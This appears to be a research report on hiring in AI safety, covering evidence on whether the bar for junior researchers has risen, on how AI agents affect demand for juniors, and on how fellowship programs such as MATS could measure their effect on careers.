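Placement rates depend heavily on whether safety jobs at AI companies count as successes. If they do, over 35% of Anthropic's past fellows succeeded. Excluding them leaves only the "many more" fellows at other organizations, and there is no figure for that group. Programs could avoid the dispute by reporting three groups separately: safety research at an AI company, other work at an AI company, and safety research elsewhere.

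These arguments apply differently to newcomers than to experienced staff. A junior hire has less influence over a company's decisions, which weakens the case for changing it from inside. But junior hires also have more to learn there, and Benton's move suggests that people can later take that experience to an organization that checks the companies. Newcomers who rule out the companies give up a route on which one employer hires more than a third of its trainees, and would have to look to government institutes, universities and nonprofits instead. LawZero, at least, has money to hire, since Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work in October 2026, though Bengio's letter was aimed at people with years of experience.

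## Has the bar for junior hires risen since 2023?

The bar has probably risen, but Anthropic is the only employer whose published figures show this, and those figures cover all of its technical staff, not just safety researchers. The share of juniors among its technical hires fell by two thirds between early 2025 and 2026. For the rest of the field, the evidence is interviews, a job board's records for 2023 and 2024, and a count of openings on a single day in June 2026. The job board carried more junior posts in 2024 than in 2023, so any tightening of junior hiring across the field probably came later.

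### More candidates, more experience or fewer junior posts

Getting hired may be harder because more people apply for each post, employers ask for more experience, or fewer posts are open to juniors. Any of these can change without the others. If an employer offers ten junior posts on the same terms every year and twice as many people apply, the average applicant's chance of being hired halves even though the requirements haven't changed.

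No one appears to publish the number of applicants per safety research post over time. The nearest substitute comes from Ryan Kidd of MATS, who said around the turn of 2026 that the AI safety field was growing about 25% a year and MATS applications 40% to 70% a year, in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. If job seekers multiplied as fast as MATS applicants, and posts as fast as the field, the number of candidates per post would rise by 12% to 36% a year, reaching 1.4 to 2.5 times its starting level after three years. Neither assumption is safe, because many people apply to MATS without applying for a job, and growth in headcount doesn't show how many vacancies employers opened.

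Vacancies may have kept pace with applications for a while. The job board run by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, carried an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024 (*Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, 2025). That 67% rise is near the top of Kidd's range for growth in applications. But the board also lists policy, operations and communications jobs, and 80,000 Hours had become better at finding jobs to list, so real growth was probably slower.

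There is no data series on how much experience employers require. MATS interviewed employers in early 2024 and again in late 2025, but the two groups differed in size and make-up, and MATS didn't publish how many interviewees held each view.

Two partial data series cover the jobs open to juniors. In 2023 and 2024, the most common roles on the 80,000 Hours job board were for people with one to four years of experience (which it calls junior) and five to nine years (mid-career), and these roles also grew the most. The board listed far fewer entry-level roles, and 80,000 Hours told readers without experience to expect to build skills elsewhere first. New graduates therefore had few openings even before any rise in the bar. The second series, from Anthropic, starts in early 2025, about when the first ends. The two can't be joined into a single trend because the Anthropic series covers one company's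 hires rather than many employers' advertisements.

### Too few people to supervise

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. He describes the result as a synthesis of impressions. His main finding is that organizations lack senior researchers who can supervise, which makes them extremely selective about juniors.

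A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work drops. Once the senior staff reach that limit, an organization gains little from another junior, even if it can afford one. It looks for people who can set their own direction and contribute almost immediately. Résumés and interviews are poor evidence of that ability, and a bad hire takes up supervision that the organization can't spare. Hiring managers therefore trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or the word of a colleague whose judgment they know, more than credentials, interviews or even publications.

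Suppose a nonprofit has two supervisors with five juniors each, the most they can handle, and wins a grant to double in size. If it promotes one of the ten juniors, it has three supervisors and nine juniors, with room for six more. If none of the ten is ready and no suitable senior person applies, it can't usefully hire any juniors. Five juniors per supervisor is cautious. In the comments on MATS's 2024 hiring study, a member of the team estimated that one manager makes room for five to ten additional researchers.

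This makes a candidate who could soon supervise others worth several who couldn't. Kidd similarly said in his interview that fast-growing teams ask whether a new person is good enough to justify the extra management and whether they could take on some of it. Hiring managers told him they had the money and a clear need, but that applicants were "not at our bar".

The limit on supervision varies by organization. Kidd said that some managers at OpenAI look after 10 to 20 people, and that one manager in Anthropic's Alignment Science team had 18. A manager with 18 reports can give each perhaps an hour or two a week, so a team that large works only if its members need little help. AI companies may therefore have more room for new researchers than nonprofits while requiring just as much independence. Teichman also found that some larger organizations could supervise more people but couldn't hire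 them because of internal headcount limits.

The shortage of supervisors already existed in early 2024. MATS tested the common claim that AI safety was mainly short of research leaders in its first study, and concluded that this was partly true, mostly of mid-sized organizations. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team commented that management was the most important role the team was hiring for. Fellowships have since grown to a projected 2,000 or more graduates a year. Programs can train a junior in months, but supervisors take years to develop, so the shortage has probably become worse, though no one seems to have counted the supervisors.

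The evidence for this account comes from fewer sources than it seems to. Weronika Żurek reached the same conclusion in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* after reading everything she could find from about three years. But she warned that, except on grantmaking, most of her material came from Kidd and MATS. MATS runs a training program, and its interviewees said such programs play a crucial part in hiring. The finding may still be right, but this is a reason to look for other sources.

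BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* comes closest to an independent check, though BlueDot also trains newcomers. The hiring managers it asked worked mostly at organizations with fewer than 50 staff, and wanted people who could take responsibility for a piece of work from the start. Because few people have years of experience in AI safety, they would accept a strong record elsewhere instead. That suits an experienced engineer changing careers much better than a recent graduate. The managers may have been thinking mainly of senior posts, since BlueDot's four example profiles all describe leads, although the engineering one also covers people without a team.

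Fellowships can serve as job trials, but some organizations in the 2025 interviews thought three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. Others asked for four-week trials, which would let them screen four to five times as many people but would give up finished research. A four-week trial would show an organization who fits its team, but if the first group is right, it would show even less about independence.

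The interviewees also asked for standard written evaluations from mentors, with separate judgments of a fellow's research taste (the ability to pick promising questions), speed, communication and independence. They found ordinary academic references of little use because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". But MATS mentors' ratings already mostly reflect a single general impression, so a longer form might tell employers little more than whether the mentor would hire the person. A calibrated answer to that question would still be useful.

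### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

For the 2024 study, MATS held 31 interviews of 30 to 120 minutes with senior researchers, organization leaders, funders and others. MATS sorted researchers into three types, and many people in the field now use this classification.

**Iterators** run experiments quickly, learn from the results and choose the next experiment well, usually within an existing line of research. MATS's main example was Ethan Perez of Anthropic. **Connectors** turn theoretical ideas about AI risk into new lines of research that others can work on, as Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has done. **Amplifiers** understand the research well enough to contribute but are most useful managing people and projects.

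| Type | Demand in early 2024 | Demand in late 2025 | Forecasts made around the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterators | Highest at AI companies and small nonprofits | Still highest, with more stress on research taste | Lower within 2–5 years for people who mainly carry out others' ideas |
| Connectors | Low, except for those with a strong record | Somewhat higher, especially combined with an iterator's skills | More valuable within two years |
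| Amplifiers | Highest at organizations with 10–30 staff | Growing | Highest of all within a year or two, according to Kidd |

The 2024 findings were fairly good news for newcomers. Interviewees told MATS they wanted, for example, "50 more iterators", about ten amplifiers to manage them, and one or two connectors. Even inexperienced iterators could be useful to a team with many experiments to run. MATS decided to favor iterators in its selection because they were comparatively easy to identify, train and place. Would-be connectors had worse prospects, since many were applying to training programs and few organizations wanted to hire them. One interviewee complained about the number of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good.

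The bar at AI companies was already high. Their safety teams were most interested in experienced iterators, and nearly every role required strong software skills because a weak programmer could struggle to work in a huge codebase. MATS estimated that an iterator from outside the field might still need six months or more of training. A junior applicant whom AI companies rejected in 2025 might well have been rejected in 2024 too.

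By late 2025, employers appeared to want more from iterators. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, Teichman said he hadn't formally checked, but his impression was that AI companies still wanted iterators while accepting that AI would largely replace iterators' skills within a few years. He thought the companies were looking for people who combined an iterator's speed with some of a connector's originality, or who at least had exceptional research taste. MATS's interviewees called taste perhaps the hardest skill to develop, and someone fresh from a coding bootcamp has had little chance to develop it.

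Most of the technical organizations in the 2025 interviews expected connectors to become more valuable as AI took over routine experiments. But Kidd expected amplifiers to be most in demand within a year or two, because AI lowers the technical skill needed to contribute, making management the constraint. On the podcast Into AI Safety, he called training amplifiers the low-hanging fruit of building the field.

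A shift in demand toward connectors or amplifiers would be harder on juniors than the situation in 2024. Iterator is the only type a capable person can become within months. Connectors take a long time to produce useful work, and amplifiers usually learn on the job, often in other industries. But the people interviewed in 2024 disagreed about which way demand would shift, and no one has tested how well leaders of AI safety organizations predict their hiring needs. Their answers also leave out organizations that don't exist yet. One commenter compared asking current employers how many connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

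### Sixty-nine openings on one day

AIS Hiring Snapshot, an unsigned project that collects vacancies directly from employers' recruitment systems, counted 69 openings at eight AI safety organizations on June 17, 2026. According to its report *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026), four (6%) were open to people early in their careers and 32 (46%) had explicitly senior titles. Only 11 openings specified a minimum number of years of experience, and the median minimum was four years.

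For these figures, AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Method & limitations* (2026) classifies an opening as accessible to early-career applicants if its title contains a word such as "intern", "fellow" or "junior", or if the advertisement asks for two years of experience or less. An opening is senior if its title contains a word such as "senior", "lead", "manager", "chief" or "founding". All other openings are classified as unspecified.

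About 33 openings, nearly half the total, have neither kind of title, and the project leaves titles such as a plain "Research Engineer" unclassified. The share open to early-career applicants would be about 54% if employers considered juniors for all of these openings and 6% if they considered juniors for none. The interviews suggest that the true share is well below 54%, but the count isn't enough to determine it.

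The classification also mixes different kinds of jobs. A chief of staff or a director of communications counts as senior, so the 46% is not the share of research posts that require seniority. "Fellow" and "intern" count as entry-level, so some of the four openings may be temporary positions and not salaried research jobs. A newcomer looking for a long-term research post might therefore have found fewer than four.

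The four-year median is weak evidence by itself. The project notes that the sample is small and that employers reuse templates, so several of the 11 figures could come from one organization's standard wording. The 80,000 Hours board uses "junior" for jobs that ask for one to four years of experience, so some openings that look closed to newcomers in the June count would have been part of the growth in junior roles that 80,000 Hours reported in 2023 and 2024.

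According to AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Coverage roster* (2026), three organizations had 51 of the 69 openings: the interpretability company Goodfire (24), the Center for AI Safety (15) and Apollo Research (12). The UK AI Security Institute had six and METR had three. Redwood Research, GovAI, Apart Research and Palisade Research were missing because the project couldn't collect their job pages automatically. The project excluded AI companies from the headline figures, but found a nearly identical early-career share on Anthropic's job board, where most openings aren't for safety work.

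The project argues that its figures understate how hard it is to enter the field, because organizations often fill senior posts without advertising them. Including those posts would lower the junior share, but not the number of junior openings. The count also misses juniors hired without advertising, such as fellows taken on by an organization that supervised them, and these may be the most common junior hires.

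The biggest limitation is that nobody made the same count in 2023, 2024 or 2025. Six percent looks very low, but the figure could have been the same three years ago. The project describes its figures as "not yet a trend". The June figures will become a useful baseline if the project repeats the count with the same rules.

A survey from the year before is more encouraging, though mainly for people in other roles. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports answers from people running AI safety organizations. Several said that talented people, or people with one to three years of relevant experience, could be hired after a short course or a fellowship, but they specifically excluded technical AI research. When Barnes asked whom they found hardest to hire, the common answers were chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and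 Europeans who understood AI. Junior technical researchers, whom most of the fellowships produce, weren't among those answers.

### Whether AI agents reduce the need for juniors

Junior research engineers write code, run experiments that someone else has designed and fix whatever breaks. AI agents can now do much of this. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, though an agent-workday doesn't necessarily produce as much as a human one. The company also said that it had met its goal of building a model that could work as an "automated research intern".

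The hiring managers in MATS's 2025 interviews expected agents to raise the bar for junior hires. They said senior engineers got much more out of these tools than juniors because they could spot badly designed code and correct it. Juniors often accepted the bad code, and others later had to rewrite it. Organizations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years.

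The best evidence that this has already happened somewhere comes from Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of Anthropic by its own staff. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed were logging six hours for every hour employees worked. Over the same period, the share of junior positions in hiring fell. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the figures from the full study:

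| | Early 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors as a share of technical hires | 27% | 9% |
| Juniors as a share of technical staff | 21% | 14% |

Junior job postings fell especially sharply after December 2025. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news summary of the study, reports that about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said in an internal survey in April 2026 that they had hired fewer people because of AI. Hiring managers had also begun to value autonomy and judgment more than technical expertise.

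These are percentages, and Anthropic tripled in size in about a year. If its technical staff grew at the same rate, then for every 100 technical employees at the start, 21 of them junior, there are now 300, 42 of them junior. The number of juniors would have doubled while their share fell by a third. If the number of technical hires a year also tripled, juniors would have gone from 27 of every 100 hires to 27 of every 300. Anthropic would then be hiring as many juniors as before, while many more people want those jobs.

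AI may not explain the whole fall. A richer and better-known company can attract experienced people who wouldn't have joined two years earlier, and new teams need leads. Anthropic's fellows may also have done work that it would otherwise have hired juniors to do. These causes are hard to separate using the study's data, although the survey of managers shows that AI was at least one of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), outside researchers interviewed by the *Guardian* questioned the company's motives and framing. Anthropic makes the AI agents and was expected at the time to go public within weeks, so it had an interest in showing that the agents change how companies work.

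Evidence from the wider US economy also shows a fall in hiring of young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. This left young workers' employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap had been 15% a year earlier.

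Most of the shortfall came from employers hiring fewer young people, and little from layoffs. It was largest in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them instead of to help them do the tasks, and more experienced workers had no comparable gap. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues suggest that AI is better at reproducing what people learn from textbooks than what they learn from practice. That fits the MATS interviews, in which employers wanted judgment that juniors hadn't had time to acquire.

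They do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it predates generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller one. But it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, so a slump in the technology industry alone is less likely to explain it.

The results apply only loosely to alignment research. The median MATS fellow is 27, according to Kidd, and in the payroll data the difference between exposed and less exposed jobs is much smaller for workers over 25. Alignment research is also a tiny field with growing budgets, while most occupations in the payroll data have no such source of new money. The findings are most worrying for a 23-year-old applying for a research engineering post straight from university, who most closely matches the workers Brynjolfsson and his colleagues describe.

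### The continuing demand for people who run experiments

In MATS's late 2025 interviews, technical organizations still strongly preferred iterators to the other two types, even though they expected AI to do more of iterators' work. Kidd said around the same time that iterators were "still the main thing everyone wants to hire". He also said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year and that FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, was doubling. Teams growing that fast are unlikely to fill every post with an experienced researcher, because there aren't enough of them.

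Part of the disagreement is about timing. The interviewees described what they wanted in late 2025 and what they expected two to five years later. Anthropic's junior postings fell most sharply just after those interviews, so the expected change may have come sooner there. No one appears to have published similar interviews with safety organizations since then, so it is hard to know whether smaller employers have followed. They may be slower to change, because a nonprofit with 15 staff has less money for agents and fewer engineers to build systems around them.

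Cheaper experiments may also reduce the need for people. In 2024, safety teams at AI companies had a long backlog of experiments, and MATS's study team thought each line of research could absorb more than 100 iterators if it had enough managers. If AI agents run experiments at a tenth of the cost, a team might do the same number with fewer people, or ten times as many with the same people. The second outcome is plausible because the field has so many open questions, but only if someone can decide which experiments are worth running and check the results.

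Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. If safety teams are in the same position, agents and juniors compete for the time of people who can tell good work from bad. An hour of a senior researcher's time will probably produce more that week if it goes to reviewing an agent's experiments than to teaching a junior. The junior may be able to supervise others in two years, and supervisors are what the field lacks most, but this matters less to an employer who expects AI to be doing the supervising by then.

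A junior who saves more attention than they take up is therefore still worth hiring. Kidd thinks young people have a good chance of meeting that standard because they have used the newest AI tools constantly, and he said some companies now let candidates use AI in coding interviews. The managers MATS interviewed had seen juniors trust these tools too much. Both could be right about different people, and interviews that allow AI at least give candidates a chance to show how well they use it.

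## Do programs speed people up, or pick those who would have got there anyway?

Programs probably do both, but no AI safety program has published a comparison that would show how much each effect matters. Placement rates can't separate the two, because programs choose applicants on much the same evidence as employers do. MATS alumni mostly credit the program with helping them. Outside AI safety, a study compared young doctors who received early supervised research training with applicants the program had turned down, and found that the training had lasting benefits.

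### Why a high placement rate proves little

Suppose one program admits people who already have a 75% chance of finding a safety job within two years and raises that chance to 80%, while another admits people with a 10% chance and raises it to 40%. The first program's placement rate is twice as high, but it brings only five extra people into the field for every 100 it admits, compared with 30 for the second.

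The best-known fellowships probably resemble the first program more than the second. MATS found that applicants' strongest references came from people at AI safety organizations, and hiring managers also rely on recommendations from people they know. An applicant with such a reference already has a contact who might recommend them for a job.

Many fellows are also very motivated. In the 2024 alumni survey, 30% of respondents said they would have come to MATS without a stipend. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, argues in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) that people like this would probably have found their way into alignment research anyway, so the outcomes MATS attributes to its program may instead result from whom it selects. But the 30% could also suggest that the program does help, since people might be willing to attend unpaid because they expect it to improve their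 prospects.

In ordinary job training, a program's placement rate is some indication of how much it helps trainees. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much US workforce programs raised participants' earnings, and found larger gains in programs that placed more trainees in jobs in the sector they had trained for. The same pattern held across the sites and years of a single program, Year Up United. The link may be weaker among AI safety fellowships, because differences in their placement rates probably depend more on whom each one admits.

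The measured effect of a program also depends on when jobs are counted. Ryan Kidd, now chief executive of MATS, wrote in reply to Thomas-Walters that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to be the deciding factor in every hire. Suppose a program brings a typical fellow's first job forward from month 20 to month 12. Comparing fellows with similar people who didn't attend would show a large effect at 18 months and almost none at 24. The fairest test would therefore use survival curves to compare how long each group took to find a job.

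Thomas-Walters also asks whether the employer would have found someone equally good without the program. If so, the program has changed who got the job without adding a researcher to the field. None of the programs she audited has published anything on this. The closest evidence she found was from 80,000 Hours, which noted that in 15 of its headhunting placements, the employer wasn't otherwise considering the candidate. Fellows have little reason to care about this, but funders do, especially if supervisors are scarce and the number of junior posts is roughly fixed.

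### What alumni say MATS changed

In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents thought their publication would "possibly" or "probably" never have appeared without MATS. Some thought MATS helped them publish sooner, by one to six months (14%) or by more than six months (10%), and 8% thought it made the publication's quality much higher. These shares add up to over 100%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one answer. MATS doesn't say whether the percentages are of all 72 respondents or of the 49 or so who had published alignment research, so the 10% could be seven people or five.

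The 78% is weaker evidence than it sounds. A respondent could honestly choose "possibly" while thinking there was a one in four chance that the work would never have appeared. The most common type of publication was a LessWrong post, which is easier to produce alone than a conference paper. The answers also concern a particular publication, and a fellow who wrote a paper with a MATS mentor might otherwise have written a different one at a university.

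MATS also asked alumni whether the program had helped with their job applications, but only those who had got past a first round of interviews, so the answers leave out anyone who applied and failed at that round. Only 8% said the program had not contributed to their progress. About half (49%) said it had increased their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them credentials that employers could recognize. These percentages all fit a group of 39 people, in which case the 8% would be three alumni.

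Respondents to the 2025 survey gave similar reasons. They named skill slightly more often than a stronger résumé, and both more often than connections or a mentor's reference. Thirteen mentioned individual support from staff. The unsigned analysis by MATS concludes that alumni named skill less often than connections and credentials. That is true only if the résumé, connections and reference are added together, for 75 mentions compared with 32 for skill, and some people may have named more than one of them.

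The mix of skill and credentials matters because a fellow who learns to run better experiments adds to the research the field can do, while a better résumé mainly helps a fellow beat other applicants for the same job. The résumé may also save the employer a long search. One commenter on the audit argued that this saving is a real benefit of selection, and Thomas-Walters agreed. She suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person.

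Some alumni described downsides to attending MATS. One had left a job as a machine-learning engineer and thought they would plausibly have improved more as an engineer by staying. Another would probably have spent more time learning to code without the program. A PhD student's relationship with their supervisor suffered slightly because the student left for a while to do unrelated work. The alumnus who came away feeling out of place in the AI safety community added that the program had slowed their involvement, though they didn't blame MATS entirely. These are a handful of answers, and many other alumni wrote "no" in response to the same question.

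Alumni are good sources on which offers they had, whether they were about to give up, and who introduced them to whom. When Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, which he co-founded, would not exist without MATS, he is describing a decision he helped to make. It is much harder for alumni to estimate how many months their job search would have taken without the program. They may overestimate its effect out of gratitude or underestimate it out of pride. MATS treats the 2025 survey as an upper limit on its impact, which is reasonable given who replied, but some alumni may still have understated the program's effect.

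Funders have relied on the same kind of evidence. In 2020 and 2023, partly to evaluate its own grants, Coefficient Giving asked people working on global catastrophic risks, or likely to, what had influenced their careers. Respondents included staff at AI companies and promising people early in their careers, according to the funder's post *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. For the 2023 survey, it tabulated the top four influences of 329 people. The funder warns that the sample was ad hoc, that some respondents came through the organizations being evaluated, and that a survey from Coefficient Giving may have made people think of programs it funds. It tries to correct for some of these biases, but a larger sample wouldn't remove them.

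### Comparing fellows with the waitlist

A better design compares fellows with people who nearly became fellows. For summer 2026, MATS made 126 offers and put 63 people on a waitlist. Mentors had listed all 189 as people they would accept, so the two groups are far more alike than fellows and rejected applicants. MATS could look everyone up 18 months after the decision, as Thomas-Walters suggests, and count who was working full-time on AI safety. Much of that information is public, so people wouldn't have to answer a survey.

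The sample would be too small to detect any but a large effect. The smallest gap that such a comparison would reliably detect is roughly

2.8 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀]

where n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the two groups, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares in each who have safety jobs. The 2.8 comes from two conventions. A program with no effect should produce a false alarm only 5% of the time (1.96), and a real effect of that size should show up 80% of the time (0.84).

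If half of the waitlisted people found safety jobs, 71% of those with offers would have to do so for the MATS study to reliably detect an effect. That gap of about 21 percentage points is 2.8 times the standard error, √(0.71 × 0.29/126 + 0.5 × 0.5/63), or 0.075. If the true gap were 10 points, which would still be a useful effect for a 12-week program, the study would have only about a one in four chance of detecting it.

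| Comparison | Group sizes | Smallest gap it would reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Offers and waitlist, one cohort | 126 and 63 | 21 points |
| Offers and waitlist, three cohorts | 378 and 189 | 12 points |
| The 30 people nearest a cutoff on each side | 30 and 30 | 32 points |
| Lottery among 126 borderline applicants | 63 and 63 | 24 points |

All four rows assume that half of the comparison group finds safety jobs. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so a year's intake would be enough to detect a gap of 12 points, and five cohorts of this size would be enough to detect a gap of 10. Most other programs are much smaller and would have to pool their records.

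Admissions from the waitlist make the program's effect harder to detect. Suppose 20 people turn down their offers and MATS gives their places to 20 people from the waitlist. Then 84% of those first offered a place and 32% of the waitlist would do the program, a difference of 52 points instead of 100. A program that raised each fellow's chance of a job by 21 points would produce a gap of only 11 points between the groups. MATS doesn't appear to have published how many people it admits from the waitlist. Counting those 20 as fellows would bring back the selection problem, because MATS presumably didn't choose them at random.

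Many rejected applicants try again. Of the roughly 2,200 applicants to MATS for summer 2026, 569 had applied before. Others get into LASR or Astra. The comparison would then measure the value of a place at MATS over the applicant's next best option, which is what a funder of MATS needs to know, but it would understate how much fellowships as a group help people.

When MATS was accepting about 15% of applicants, Kidd wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers who couldn't find anything better. He thought a junior researcher's realistic next best option was to apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails. If he is right, waitlisted people should take noticeably longer to find jobs than those admitted, and MATS could check this because it has their names.

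### Cutoffs and lotteries

Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below an admission cutoff. A program might admit someone with 71 points and reject someone with 69, though the two are about equally able. If the first finds a job sooner, the program probably helped. She notes that other researchers have used such designs to study early-career grants and a start-up accelerator.

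The design works only if scores are imprecise near the cutoff, and they probably are. Thomas-Walters cites one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers, made early on and again later. The average rating barely changed, but the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two junior researchers who did best were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

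The design would be difficult to use at MATS, though. A composite score decides who reaches the final stage, and MATS found that mentors almost never choose people near the bottom of that group. Hardly anyone on either side of the score cutoff becomes a fellow, so comparing them would provide almost no evidence of the fellowship's effect. A study would instead need to compare the last person offered a place on each mentor's list with the first person on the waitlist. But each list is short, and the lists are hard to combine because one mentor's third choice may be stronger than another's first.

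The results would also describe only borderline applicants. Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants to ML4Good's AI safety bootcamps objected that programs exist mainly for their best few participants. In this rater's rough estimate, the top three in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and no rejected applicant is comparable to them. When another commenter raised a similar worry, Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a program may make more difference to those near the cutoff. Neither she nor the rater offered data, and a study of borderline applicants wouldn't settle the question, though it would help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places.

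Random admission would remove the doubt about whether the two groups started out alike. Some commenters on the audit suggested that MATS hold a lottery among its best applicants for one cohort. Kidd objected that artificial general intelligence may be only a few years away and that every cohort counts, so even slightly worse fellows could do serious harm by wasting the best mentors' time. He added that mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and that MATS can't make them take anyone they don't want. He also noted that the program's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear.

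He did see a case for a randomized cohort, which he thought might show how fellowships compare with other ways to spend money on AI safety, help donors judge what the work is worth, and let MATS staff move to something more useful if the effect turned out to be small.

In 2026, MATS could have run a lottery without making mentors work with anyone they had rejected, because mentors had already listed 189 people they would accept. It could have given 63 places to the mentors' top choices and drawn lots among the other 126 people for the remaining 63. The harm to research would depend on how well mentors can rank the people in the middle of their lists. MATS found that application data explain at most a quarter of the variation in fellows' later ratings, which suggests mentors can't rank them very precisely. But with 63 people in each group, one lottery would detect only a gap of about 24 percentage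 points or more.

Thomas-Walters answered that Kidd's sense of urgency is a reason to prefer her retrospective version, which would not deny anyone a place. People applied to get into a program, not to take part in a study, so to protect their privacy, programs would need fresh consent or a documented legal basis for using the records. Programs should also publish their definition of success before looking at the results. One commenter noted that a program could otherwise run the analysis privately and release it only if it liked the answer.

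### Has anyone made the comparison?

Apparently no one has published a test of this question for AI safety programs. Thomas-Walters audited 17 programs, including MATS, ARENA, LASR, Astra, SPAR, BlueDot and the Anthropic Fellows Program, and found that none had published a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomized trial. BlueDot's follow-up of its 2022 course, for instance, covers the 342 people it offered places but not the 108 it turned away. Clay publicly asked for collaborators to study the question with his alumni profiles, but Thomas-Walters found no sign that anyone had done the study.

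According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results, so outsiders can't tell whether it looked at rejected applicants. In August 2026 the funder reported that career programs vary widely in how they track outcomes, and said it was considering a project to set clearer standards (Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP*). ML4Good, which wasn't in the audit, published its own impact assessment in response and aims to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

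A related case shows how hard it can be to interpret a comparison between accepted and rejected applicants. Yale's effective altruism group ran an introductory fellowship, and in the discussion under *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, one of its organizers could recall only about three rejected applicants who had become involved anyway. The fellowship may have drawn people in, or the group may have picked people who would have become involved without it. Rejection can also put people off, which could explain part of the gap between fellows and rejected applicants.

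The best comparison comes from medicine. Between 1965 and 1975, many young American doctors applied to the Associate Training Program at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) because it let them do their military service in a laboratory during the Vietnam War. Those admitted trained for two or three years under leading biomedical researchers. Pierre Azoulay, Wesley Greenblatt and Misty Heggeness followed 3,075 male applicants who had passed a first screening and reached the interview, of whom the program accepted 1,929 and rejected 1,146.

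Interviews with former officials and trainees suggested that the final choice depended more on chance in the interview than on signs of research talent. The researchers tracked everyone's publications, citations, patents and NIH grants through 2017, when the youngest was 65. The trainees had more publications, citations and grants than the applicants who were not chosen. They were also more likely to enter research posts and stayed in them longer, according to *Early Experience with Intensive Research Has Long-Lasting Effects* (2019), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

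This is good evidence that supervised research can change a career, though not proof, since interviewers may have spotted talent that the records don't show. A fellowship would probably have a smaller effect, because the NIH program lasted at least eight times as long as the 12 weeks of MATS, and its applicants were new to research, while many MATS applicants already have research experience. The study was also large enough to detect a gap of about five points.

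Like AI safety programs, most job training programs lack such evidence. Chetty and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the roughly 5,000 job training programs in the United States have had a randomized trial. To try to fill the gap, they used tax records to predict what each trainee would have earned without the program. Their estimates closely matched those from 37 randomized trials, with a typical error of $2,073 a year, compared with $2,126 for the trials themselves. Older statistical methods did much worse on the same trials.

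Researchers could try this in AI safety by matching fellows' public profiles with those of similar engineers and PhD students who never did a fellowship. But motivation isn't visible in a work history, and it may matter more for a career change into a small field than for a job in a trained sector. Chetty and his colleagues could measure how much such hidden differences biased their estimates only because they had the 37 trials. They advise against using the method in a new field without trials there, and AI safety has none.

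## Can a newcomer still get there in one to two years?

Some newcomers still can. On the 2026 calendar, an experienced machine-learning engineer who gets into a fellowship at the first attempt could start a salaried research job 8 to 13 months after deciding to switch. A new graduate who needs some study first and gets in at the second attempt would take about two years. A software developer who has to learn machine learning in the evenings would take closer to three years. These estimates apply only to people who get a place, and most applicants don't.

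### Where the estimate comes from

Since 2018, career advisers and researchers have given figures for how long newcomers need that range from six weeks to several years. The shortest were for people who were already strong software engineers. No single source seems to have established one to two years as the normal time.

In January 2018, Daniel Ziegler had strong software skills but only basic knowledge of machine learning, and he wanted to join an AI safety team. He asked Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, what to study, and spent about six weeks studying deep reinforcement learning full-time with a housemate. They read 20 to 30 papers and wrote their own versions of a handful of important algorithms, spending 2 to 10 days on each. OpenAI then hired him as an engineer on the safety team. 80,000 Hours compared those six weeks with the six years his PhD might have taken, and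 reported his view that many others could do the same.

Catherine Olsson, then an engineer at Google Brain, turned Ziegler's experience into a guide, 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018). She wrote that readers needed a technical degree or similar experience, the ability to pass a Google software interview and, usually, a willingness to move to London or San Francisco. Even readers who met these conditions would need at least 200 hours to learn to write and debug machine-learning algorithms. Ziegler also had the advantage that the team's leader had told him what the team wanted.

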